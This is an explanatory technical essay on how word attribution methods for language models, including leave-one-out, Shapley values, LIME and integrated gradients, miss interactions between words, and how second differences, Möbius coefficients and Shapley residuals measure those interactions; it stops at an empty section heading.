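# Interactions between words in language model attribution: why single-word scores miss them and how they are measured

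## How words are scored: masking, gradients and Shapley values

Word attribution methods explain a language model's output for a particular input by scoring how much each word contributed to it. If a model labels a film review as negative, "dull" might get a large score, "plot" a small one and "the" a score near zero. Developers use these scores to trace errors and to check whether a model relies on words irrelevant to its task. Models process tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the scores are calculated the same way for both.

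One number per word is easy to read, but words also change one another's effects. For example, "not" reverses "good", and "kick the bucket" has little to do with buckets. An interaction between words is, roughly, the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. Most methods for measuring interactions start the same way as many single-word scores, by hiding some of the words, running the model again and measuring how the output changes.

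### Hiding a word

Suppose we want to know how "not" affects a model's answer to the prompt "Review: not good. Is this review positive or negative?" Masking "not" means removing it or replacing it with something neutral, while keeping the rest of the prompt. The simplest way is to delete it, which leaves "Review: good." before the question. But deletion also shortens the prompt and moves every later word one position earlier.

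Replacing a word with a mask token, a placeholder symbol, keeps the input the same length. Models such as BERT, which are trained to guess hidden words, already have a mask token. Models that write text from left to right usually don't, so the researcher has to pick one. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does this for each model it studies, and makes the swap in the embedding, the list of numbers that encodes a word inside the model. A similar method is to set the embedding to zero. As *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out, multiplying an embedding by zero has the same effect as using a mask token whose embedding is all zeros, and multiplication can also keep a word at partial strength, such as a quarter. Researchers can also leave the word in place and block attention to it. Attention is the mechanism by which these models pass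 information between positions.

Another method replaces "not" with other words ("very", "quite", "really") and averages the outputs. Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed this in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) because replacing a word with a zero produces a sentence unlike anything in the training data. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts, keeping the position but allowing any token in the vocabulary to fill it.

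The reference input, which many papers call a "baseline", is the fixed text or embedding that replaces the masked words. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of hiding tokens. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on two classification tasks, with ten random seeds each, then measured accuracy with 20, 50 or 80 percent of tokens hidden at random. Each method hid the same tokens, so differences in accuracy suggest how unfamiliar the masked text was to the model. Blocking attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy least. On film reviews,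 zero embeddings left BERT up to 10.45 points less accurate than mask tokens did, and deletion left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocked attention did. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Substitutes nevertheless have the strongest theoretical support. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *Explaining by Removing* that averaging over the missing words in proportion to their probability, given the words that remain, is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. This is compatible with the last result, because nobody has the true probabilities, and Hase and colleagues had to draw their substitutes from another model. The choice of masking method may matter less for models that generate text. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compares blocked attention with random replacement tokens and reports little difference for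 Mistral 7B. For GPT-2, random tokens gave slightly less faithful explanations, but the ranking of the attribution methods stayed the same. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the exact numbers cannot be assumed to hold for current ones. Still, a score depends on both the model and the masking method, and some apparent interactions are artefacts of the masking.

### The value function

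After hiding some words, we have to choose what to measure. For the review prompt, we could use the probability p of the answer "positive", or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p = 0.5. For a free-form answer, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recomputes the probability of the original response with part of the prompt hidden. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, use the log-probability of the class that the model predicted.

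The effects of two words can add up exactly on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. Suppose each word adds 2 to the log-odds, starting from zero. The first word raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent, and the second raises it only from 88 to 98 percent.

Scoring words is also harder when the model generates text, because its output can change each time it runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) therefore samples several outputs for each masked prompt, turns each into a number and averages the numbers. Sampling new outputs can break some of the guarantees that attribution methods have when the output is fixed.

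Once the masking method and the output to measure are chosen, the value function v(S) gives the measured output when the words in a set S are visible and all others are masked. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing explanation methods differ only in how they remove parts of the input, what they measure, and how they summarize v(S). Some summarizing is unavoidable because a text of n words has 2ⁿ sets of visible words, which is 1,024 for ten words and more than a billion for thirty.

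For "not good" there are only four. The values below are invented, but a sentiment classifier could well produce something like them.

| Visible words | v(S), log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 50% |
| "good" | 2 | 88% |
| "not" | −0.5 | 38% |
| "not good" | −1.5 | 18% |

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The leave-one-out score of a word i is the change in the value function when that word alone is masked, v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the full set of words. For "good" this gives −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0, and for "not" it gives −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. The negative score for "good" is correct because leave-one-out measures only the effect of adding a word to all the others, and adding "good" when "not" is already there makes the verdict more negative.

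Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased it. A negative score means that the classifier did better without the word. For example, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, judged faster methods against leave-one-out because it depends only on a model's inputs and outputs, not on how the network is built. Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model per word, which they consider prohibitive for modern models.

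However, the scores for "not" and "good" sum to −4.5, while the whole phrase moved the output only from 0 to −1.5. The mismatch is clearer in a toy function that You and colleagues use for another purpose, which multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Setting any one factor to zero reduces the product to zero, so each factor scores 24 and the scores total 72.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, balances the books. Start with every word masked, reveal the words one at a time in some order, and note how much each one changes the output on arrival. Then average over all orders. If "good" comes first it contributes 2, and if it comes after "not" it contributes −1.0, so its Shapley value is 0.5. For "not" the two contributions are −0.5 and −3.5, with an average of −2.0. In general, for n words,

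φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain word i and |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The second is the marginal contribution of i to S.

The two values, 0.5 and −2.0, sum to −1.5, which equals v(N) − v(∅), the change in output from the fully masked prompt to the full one. Shapley values always sum to this difference, a property called efficiency. They also give equal scores to words that contribute equally whichever other words are present, and zero to a word that never changes the output. If the value function is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores under those two. The Shapley value is the only scoring rule with all four properties.

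Chen and colleagues motivate the method with a line from a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." On its own, "not" carries no sentiment and should score about zero, yet it clearly affects the verdict. Averaging over contexts captures this effect, but it also combines contributions that differ widely. The 0.5 for "good" is the mean of +2 and −1.0, and "good" contributes 0.5 in neither context. An exact calculation also needs all 2ⁿ values, so in practice people sample orders or sets of words. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of model runs by considering only each word's neighbours.

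### Fitting a line to random masks

A different route is to mask words at random many times and fit a simple function to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME. Each word becomes a switch, on or off. LIME draws random settings of the switches, runs the model on each resulting text and gives more weight to texts that resemble the original. It then looks for an intercept b₀ and one coefficient bᵢ per word that minimise

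Σ π(S) × [ b₀ + Σ bᵢ − v(S) ]²,

where the inner sum covers the visible words and π(S) is the weight. The coefficients are the word scores, and the fitted function is called a surrogate. To keep the explanation short, LIME first picks a limited number of words with the Lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so drives many of them to zero. It then refits the chosen words by ordinary least squares.

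Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training texts, 99 percent of which belonged to "Atheism". The single-word scores were enough to reveal a problem, without any measure of interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful where the model is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained, and suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits.

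LIME looks like a rival to leave-one-out and the Shapley value, but all three turn out to be close relatives. Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty, the choice of weights alone decides which score comes out. Put all the weight on the full text and the texts with one word missing, and the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. Weight every set equally and they are Banzhaf values, which average a word's contribution over all sets of the other words and not over all orders. The weights for Shapley values come from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they are the basis of a widely used estimator, Kernel SHAP:

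π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

with C(n, |S|) the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to be exact at both ends and so guarantees efficiency.

In the "not good" example, a surrogate with the leave-one-out weights has an intercept of 3. It matches the true values for "not good", "good" and "not", but predicts 3 for the prompt with neither word, where the true value is 0. The Shapley surrogate matches the true values for the prompt with neither word and the prompt with both, but it predicts 0.5 for "good" alone (true value 2) and −2.0 for "not" alone (true value −0.5). No sum of word effects matches all four values, so choosing between the two scores means choosing which masked prompts the sum should get right.

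### Gradients

Some methods avoid masking words one by one and use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the numbers in a word's embedding change. Gradient times input multiplies each of those numbers by its gradient and sums the products for each word. In a linear model with a zero reference input this recovers each word's contribution exactly, but it fails where the output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level: at x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, although x is responsible for the whole change. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

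IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding as x′. As with Shapley values, the scores sum to the total change in output. Integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas Shapley values take one run per word for each order in which words are added. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a reference input of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) classes both gradient scores and Shapley values as first-order, meaning that each number describes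 the influence of a single variable.

### Words that occur together and words that interact

"Hong" and "Kong" nearly always appear together, so they are correlated in text, but they interact in a model only if their combined effect on its output differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) illustrates interaction with the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂. Here x₁ and x₂ interact whenever w₃ is not zero, regardless of how often they occur together.

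Interaction and correlation are easy to confuse, partly because, as *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) notes, interacting features are often correlated. Covert and colleagues add to the confusion by listing "correlations" among the "complex feature interactions" that Shapley values account for. Chen and colleagues more carefully measure statistical dependence between words separately, using a form of mutual information, and use it to bound the error of their approximation.

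Masking can still let correlations between words affect the scores. Suppose a model only adds 1 to the log-odds of "this text is about Asia" for "Hong" and another 1 for "Kong". If a neutral reference input replaces hidden words, v(S) is 0 with neither word visible, 1 with either and 2 with both, so each word has a leave-one-out score of 1. If hidden words are instead replaced by likely substitutes given the visible words, "Hong" is the likely substitute when only "Kong" is visible, and vice versa. v(S) then stays near 2 when either word is hidden, and both leave-one-out scores fall to about zero. The words look redundant even though the model only adds their contributions. Lundberg and Lee, who define v(S) by averages of this kind, say that the order of adding features can matter because the model is non-linear or because the inputs are not independent.

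*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives an example with both an interaction and correlated features. For two standardised features with correlation 0.3, the Shapley value of the first is x₁ + x₁x₂ − 0.3. The first term is the feature's own effect, the second is its half of the interaction, and the correlation enters only through the average that the method subtracts. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7 the score is zero, even though the feature affects the model's output. If the features were uncorrelated, the score for the same model at the same point would be 0.3.

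## What a single score per word cannot show

Suppose three hypothetical spam filters score the message "free prize". Each outputs 0 when both words are masked and 1 when both are visible, so the filters can differ only when exactly one word is visible. The adding filter gives half a point for each visible word. The AND filter outputs 1 only if both words are visible, and the OR filter outputs 1 if at least one is.

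| Filter | Neither word | "free" only | "prize" only | Both words | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row. In the AND filter, the word added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each word averages ½ over the two orders. In the OR filter, the first contributes 1 and the other 0, so the averages are again ½. But a spammer can get past the AND filter by deleting one word, while the same deletion has no effect on the OR filter.

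Leave-one-out separates the three rows, but its scores are easy to misread. The OR filter's two words together account for its whole output, yet each scores 0, just as it would if the output did not depend on the message at all. Covert and colleagues' survey includes the opposite approach, which reveals each word on its own and measures v(a) − v(∅). This gives the AND filter 0, 0 and the OR filter 1, 1. With two words, the Shapley value is the average of a word's score on its own and its leave-one-out score, so the AND and OR filters get the same Shapley values.

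### The second difference

One more quantity separates the filters directly. For two words a and b it is

I(a, b) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅),

where v(ab) is the output with both visible. This second difference is 0 for the adding filter, +1 for the AND filter and −1 for the OR filter. It compares the real output with the additive baseline, which would predict v(a) + v(b) − v(∅) for the pair. It also equals the effect of a when b is visible minus the effect of a when b is masked, and swapping the two words leaves it unchanged. For two words, this is what "interaction" means from here on.

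In the "not good" example, the interaction is −1.5 − 2 − (−0.5) + 0 = −3. If the two words acted independently, the log-odds of "positive" would be 1.5, a probability of 82 percent instead of 18. The sum of the leave-one-out scores also differs from the change in output by −3, because for two words this difference always equals the interaction. Shapley values remove the difference by giving half of the interaction to each word, so the sum of the scores does not reveal the interaction.

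A positive interaction is called a synergy and a negative one a redundancy, but these names can mislead. "Not" and "good" are hardly redundant in the everyday sense, since "not" reverses the effect of "good". The sign also depends on the output. If the researcher measures the log-odds of "negative" instead, the same interaction becomes +3. The two effects subtracted in the second difference distinguish a reversal from a repetition. "Good" contributes +2 alone and −1 after "not", so its effect changes sign. In the OR filter, where the words repeat each other, the effect of "free" shrinks from 1 to 0 when "prize" is present.

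The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the model's output. In the earlier example of two words that each add 2 to the log-odds, the interaction is 0 in log-odds, but in probabilities it is 98 − 88 − 88 + 50, or −28 percentage points. A reported interaction therefore means little unless the report also states the value function.

### Möbius coefficients

With three words, there can be an effect that needs all of them. Möbius coefficients extend the second difference to sets of any size:

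m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a single word this gives v(a) − v(∅), and for a pair it gives the second difference. For three words it is

m(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅).

The alternating signs remove the contributions of smaller groups. Adding the coefficients of all subsets of S gives v(S), so the full list of coefficients contains the same information as the value function.

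Two functions from Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, make a convenient check. One is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the other is x₁ + 2x₂x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1) both return 3, and both give every variable a Shapley value of 1. Increasing x₂ slightly, however, raises the second function twice as fast as the first. With zero standing in for hidden variables, the second function has these values:

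| Visible variables | v(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 3 | 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Only two coefficients are non-zero, and they match the two terms of the formula. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃, each variable alone would have a coefficient of 1, and all other coefficients would be zero.

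The single-word scores differ in how they count joint effects. Scoring a word on its own gives m(i), which includes no joint effects. Its leave-one-out score is the sum of m(S) over all sets S that contain the word, so every word in a group gets the group's full joint effect. The Shapley value divides each m(S) equally among the words in S before summing. For "good" in "not good", the three scores are 2, 2 − 3 = −1, and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

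An idiom such as "break a leg" shows why measuring interactions between pairs of words may not be enough. Suppose a toy model outputs 1 for "this is a wish of good luck" if it sees all three words, and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient is m(abc) = 1. With the third word masked, every pair has a second difference of 0. With the third word visible, the second difference is m(ab) + m(abc) = 1. The interaction between two words therefore depends on which other words are present, and each pair in a text of n words has 2ⁿ⁻² possible contexts. Baniecki and colleagues describe the Möbius transform as a principled way to isolate pure interactions, but because it has 2ⁿ terms, researchers have turned to indices that spread the higher-order effects over smaller sets.

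Real models seem to treat idioms less additively than other text, at least in part. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured second differences in BERT and GPT-2 on sentences of up to 50 tokens, masking one or both members of a pair with a padding token and leaving the rest visible. The output was a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so each pair produced a vector of second differences, whose length they divided by the length of the unmasked output. Interactions weakened as the two tokens moved apart and as the predicted token moved further away, so a fair comparison had to hold both distances fixed. In BERT, pairs inside the same multiword expression interacted more than the average pair across these distances, while in GPT-2 they did so mainly at longer distances. Because a vector's length is never negative, these results show that the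 words' effects were not additive, but not whether the cause was synergy or redundancy.

### The doctor and his patient

Ordinary prompts, like the OR filter, often contain words that make one another nearly unnecessary. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPROMPT*, give the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". "Doctor" and "patient" shape the story, but if only one of them is removed, the model can infer it from the other and write much the same story, so both get low leave-one-out scores. They argue that "his" would rank highest, which is plausible because nothing else in the prompt indicates whether the doctor is a man.

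Chang and colleagues offer this as an illustration, without measured scores, but some invented numbers make the arithmetic clear. Keep the rest of the prompt visible throughout, and let v be the probability of the original story, rescaled to 1.0 for the full prompt and 0 for the prompt without either noun. Suppose v is 0.8 when the model sees only one of the two nouns. Then:

- each noun has a leave-one-out score of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2;
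- their interaction is 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.6;
- each noun has a Shapley value, within this pair, of (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5.

If masking "his" lowers v by 0.3, "his" ranks first in a leave-one-out ranking, and the nouns seem hardly to matter. The nouns' Shapley values, 0.5 each, correct that impression. But these values would be the same if the nouns contributed independently, and then deleting one would lower v by half instead of a fifth.

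Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to the two words being "semantically correlated". Correlation is not the same as interaction, but here it leads to one because the model has learned that doctors have patients, so its output changes less than the additive baseline predicts. No substitute word fills the gap, as one did in the "Hong Kong" example. One weakness of the example is that deleting "patient" leaves "Write a story about the doctor and his", which is incomplete. A model might complete it with "patient" or "wife", or ask what the user meant. Only a test on an actual model could show whether the redundancy is as strong as the example suggests.

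Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features. To address this problem, Chang and colleagues search for a set of words that most reduces the probability of the original response when masked together.

### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose the Shapley residual as a measure of how much interaction Shapley values hide. Each set of visible words is a corner of a cube (a square for two words), with an edge between any two sets that differ by one word. The calculation for word i starts by assigning i's marginal contribution to each edge where i is added, and 0 to all other edges.

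If i does not interact with anything, all of its edges carry the same number. A function that equals that number at corners where i is visible and 0 elsewhere then has differences that match the numbers on all the edges. If i does interact, no function on the corners fits exactly, so Kumar and colleagues use the one that fits best by least squares. The change in this function from the empty set to the full set is the Shapley value of i, and the remaining errors on the edges form the residual.

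For two words, the length of each word's residual is half the absolute value of the interaction. This length is 0 for the adding filter, 1.5 for each word in "not good", and ½ for both the AND and OR filters. A nonzero length therefore shows that a Shapley value hides an interaction, but not which kind. Residuals can also help locate the interaction. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residuals of x₁ and of the set {x₂, x₃} are zero, but the individual residuals of x₂ and x₃ are not, so x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

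The most worrying case is a score near zero that results from large effects cancelling out. Kumar and colleagues construct an admissions rule, g + d − 2gd, where g is +1 or −1 for the applicant's gender and d is +1 or −1 for the department. The rule admits an applicant only if the result is positive, which happens when g and d have opposite signs. An applicant with g = d = 1 is rejected but would be admitted if they were the other gender. If each variable averages zero, both Shapley values for this applicant are 0. Gender contributes +1 when the department is hidden and −1 when it is known, so its contributions average to 0 and the score does not show the discrimination.

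They found the same pattern in a trained model, a small decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. At one input, revealing a light level of 320 raised the average prediction from 0.24 to 0.40. When the hour (10) was already revealed, the same light level lowered the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01. Light's two contributions, +0.16 and −0.24, average −0.04. A developer who saw only that score would probably dismiss light, even though its interaction with the hour is −0.40.

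A large residual can come from the masking method rather than from an interaction in the model. Kumar and colleagues consider the additive function x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1) and replace hidden variables with their expected values given the visible ones. If the two variables have a positive correlation α, both residuals are 2α. If the hidden values are instead drawn independently of the visible ones, both residuals are zero.

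The larger obstacle for language models is computation. An exact residual requires v(S) for every subset S, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features, where the residual vector has a million to a billion entries. Many prompts are longer than that. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether residuals would help people make better decisions, since residuals are no easier to understand than Shapley values.

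### What the impossibility theorems prove

Residuals measure what the scores omit for one model at one input. More generally, the scores alone cannot determine whether deleting a word will change a model's output. The AND and OR spam filters both have Shapley values of ½ and ½, but deleting "free" changes the output of the AND filter only. Any rule that predicts the effect of the deletion from these scores must give the same answer for both filters, so it does no better than chance across the two.

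Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result of this kind for any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity means that when models are added together, their scores add too. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume that inputs can take many values, as continuous inputs do, and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

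The functions F(x) = x and G(x) = 3x − 2x² give some idea of why. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method with a reference input of 0 must give x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises F and lowers G. The user wanted to know the effect of that small increase, but the score measures the total change from the reference input. Interaction scores would not help here because there is only one input, so the theorems concern a wider problem than the one in the AND and OR filters.

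The theorems from Bilodeau and colleagues are also easy to overstate. They prove that a method can fail, not that it fails on a particular language model, and the paper's experiments use tabular data and images rather than text. Word embeddings are continuous, so integrated gradients on embeddings can satisfy the theorems' assumption about inputs. The assumption does not hold if an explanation treats each word only as visible or masked, because the input then has just two values per word, although the AND and OR filters show that Shapley values can mislead there too. Leave-one-out is not complete, so the theorems do not cover it. It measures exactly what happens if one word alone disappears. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding what you want to know about the model, then querying it repeatedly to find out.

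Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion. They start with all the functions a model might be, keep those that match its prediction at one input, and then keep only those that also match its explanation there. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the remaining class of functions less able to fit random labels. By this standard, Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees of limited depth if the comparison uses enough data points.

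Single-word scores miss interactions partly because there are too few scores to determine them. If the prediction is already known, the Shapley values of n words give n equations for 2ⁿ − 1 unknown values of v(S). For two words, there are two equations and three unknowns, and the interaction is the one quantity left undetermined. For ten words, there are ten equations and 1,023 unknowns.

Counting cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Günther and colleagues prove the same negative result for sums of deep one-feature trees. These models contain no interactions, and Shapley values recover each feature's contribution at the input exactly, but they give too little information about what such a flexible function does at other inputs. Describing the function at other inputs is a demanding standard for word attribution, which usually aims to explain one output for one text. The results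 are also for tabular data. They are a good reason not to generalise from one prompt's scores to the next prompt, but they do not show that the scores are useless for the prompt being explained.

### A fair summary

A defender of single scores can accept all this and reply that the scores were never meant to be a full description. Covert and colleagues write that a model's dependencies are generally too complex to communicate fully, so an explanation has to be a concise summary. The entry *Shapley Value* (2017) in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* calls the value "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". On this reading, ½ is the expected contribution of "free" before anyone knows whether "prize" will be present. An average can be correct even though it omits the spread. And since the two words play identical roles in each filter, an equal division of credit seems at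 least as fair as any other.

This seems right for questions about shares of credit, but it does not help someone who wants to know which word to delete, or whether a word would have the same effect in a different sentence. Chen and colleagues introduce the Shapley value under the heading of "measuring interaction between features", and interactions do affect the score. The 0.5 for "good" includes half of the −3, but a reader who sees only the 0.5 cannot recover the −3.

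A developer could keep the single scores and also check pairs of words. For a text of thirty words, running the model once on the full text and once with each word and each pair masked takes 466 runs, while masking every possible set would take more than a billion. The 466 runs are enough to calculate the second difference of every pair with all the other words visible, which would reveal the interaction between "doctor" and "patient". Checking pairs can still miss interactions in larger groups. If "free", "prize" and "winner" are each enough to trigger the OR filter, masking any one or two of them changes nothing, so all three second differences are zero.

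## Prompt studies that change one word at a time

Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to a question leads many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, which often makes the answer more accurate. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr and colleagues (2025) asked which of these words matters most. Their ZIP score (Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation) rates each word of a prompt by how often changing it changes the model's answer. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples.

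### The ZIP score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Write variants of the prompt that each change one word. A variant replaces the word with a synonym, replaces it with a co-hyponym (another member of the same category, as "cat" is for "dog"), or deletes it.
2. Filter out unsuitable variants.
3. Give the model the same problems with the original prompt and with each variant, and count how often the two answers disagree.
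4. Average the disagreement over all variants of the word. This average is the word's ZIP score.
5. Test whether the disagreement is significantly larger than the disagreement between repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

Without the last step, a word could get a high score just because the model's answers vary from run to run.

The deletion variants amount to a leave-one-out test in which the value function is agreement with the original answer. The synonym and co-hyponym variants instead test whether the exact wording matters. Averaging them with the deletions can hide this difference. With one variant of each kind, a word whose synonym changes 10 percent of answers and whose deletion changes 50 percent gets the same score as a word for which both figures are 30 percent. The score also counts a variant that corrects a wrong answer as much as one that spoils a right answer.

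Gohari Sadr and colleagues applied the score to seven widely used prompts and four models, with 150 problems from each dataset. "Think" and "step-by-step" both scored high, but which scored higher depended on the model and the task.

To check the method, they also wrote 20 prompts in which one known word determines the output. "Print the word lemon" would be such a prompt, with "lemon" as the key word. The ZIP score identified the key word 90 percent of the time and LIME 60 percent. This is encouraging, but 20 prompts is a small sample, and the test doesn't measure interactions because each prompt has only one decisive word. A harder test would include prompts such as "Answer in French. Use only French." As in the OR filter, each "French" could score near zero because the other is enough to get an answer in French.

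### Three words with nearly the same score

One of the seven prompts is "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information in the problem description". On AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, three of its ten words score 30.7, 30.4 and 30.3. The order of these three words isn't meaningful, because with 150 problems a disagreement rate of 30 percent has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores corresponds to less than one problem.

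It is harder to say why the scores are so similar. For simplicity, the invented figures below cover only deletions, and only two of the words. They show the percentage of answers that change.

| Explanation | Delete the first word | Delete the second word | Delete both | Make a trivial edit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words have separate effects | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| The words work only together | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
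| Each word can partly replace the other | 30 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| The model reacts to any edit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A study that changes one word at a time fills in only the first two columns, which are the same in every row. Deleting both words separates the first three explanations. With agreement as the value function, the interaction is the sum of the two single disagreements minus the joint one, which gives 0, +30 and −30 for these explanations. But a model that reacts to any edit also gets +30, so it looks like synergy, and only the trivial edit distinguishes the two. Comparing against repeated runs does not help, since a model can answer the same prompt consistently and still change its answer whenever the wording changes.

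Gohari Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that studying words in isolation ignores how words depend on one another, and they call it a "necessary simplification". "Necessary" seems too strong for a case like this one. Deleting each pair of the three words, and then all three, takes four extra prompts, or 600 extra runs per model on 150 problems. Another prompt with a trivial edit would add 150 runs.

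### What counts as one word

Gohari Sadr and colleagues split prompts at spaces, so "step-by-step" counts as one word, and comparing its score with that of "think" partly means comparing a phrase with a word. Without hyphens, it would be three words, and the scores could differ. Suppose a model reasons aloud whenever the prompt contains at least one "step". Deleting the hyphenated phrase removes the effect, so the phrase scores high. Deleting one "step" from the unhyphenated version changes nothing, so each "step" scores zero and "think" may score highest. The two "steps" are redundant in both versions, but the hyphenated phrase is deleted as a unit, so the redundancy doesn't affect its score.

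Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a similar problem within words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* scores each token of prompts that use labels such as "Sentence:" and "Question:". "Sentence" scores high in most of the models but lower in GPT-Neo, whose tokenizer cuts the word in two. In another prompt, every model shown splits "Passage" but not "Question", and "Passage" scores lower. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since "age" is not hard to guess if "Pass" stays visible.

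A word fragment can also have a surprising effect by itself. Llama-3.2-1B gave a confused response when the prompt used the label "Passage". Changing the label to "Sentence" made the response more coherent, and so did replacing only the fragment "age" with "entence", which made the nonsense word "Passentence".

One remedy is to score the tokens and then combine their scores into one for the word. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a paper on explaining speech-to-text models, describes the usual methods, averaging and taking the maximum, as simplistic. If a word's three tokens score 3, 0 and 0, the average is 1 but the maximum is 3. Both methods miss a word's importance if its tokens are redundant and all score zero.

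The alternative is to choose the units first and change each as a whole. Captum, a software library for attribution, lets users do this with tokens, words, phrases or sentences. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons for doing so. A tokenizer may cut "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and changing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city produces the name of a city that doesn't exist. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) scores whole words first, partly because tokenizers break up medical terms and blood pressure readings such as "68/40", and then repeats the analysis on tokens.

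Larger units avoid splitting phrases whose words belong together, but they also hide any interaction between those words. Two rankings of the "most important words" are comparable only if they use the same units.

### A suffix that outweighs its strongest word

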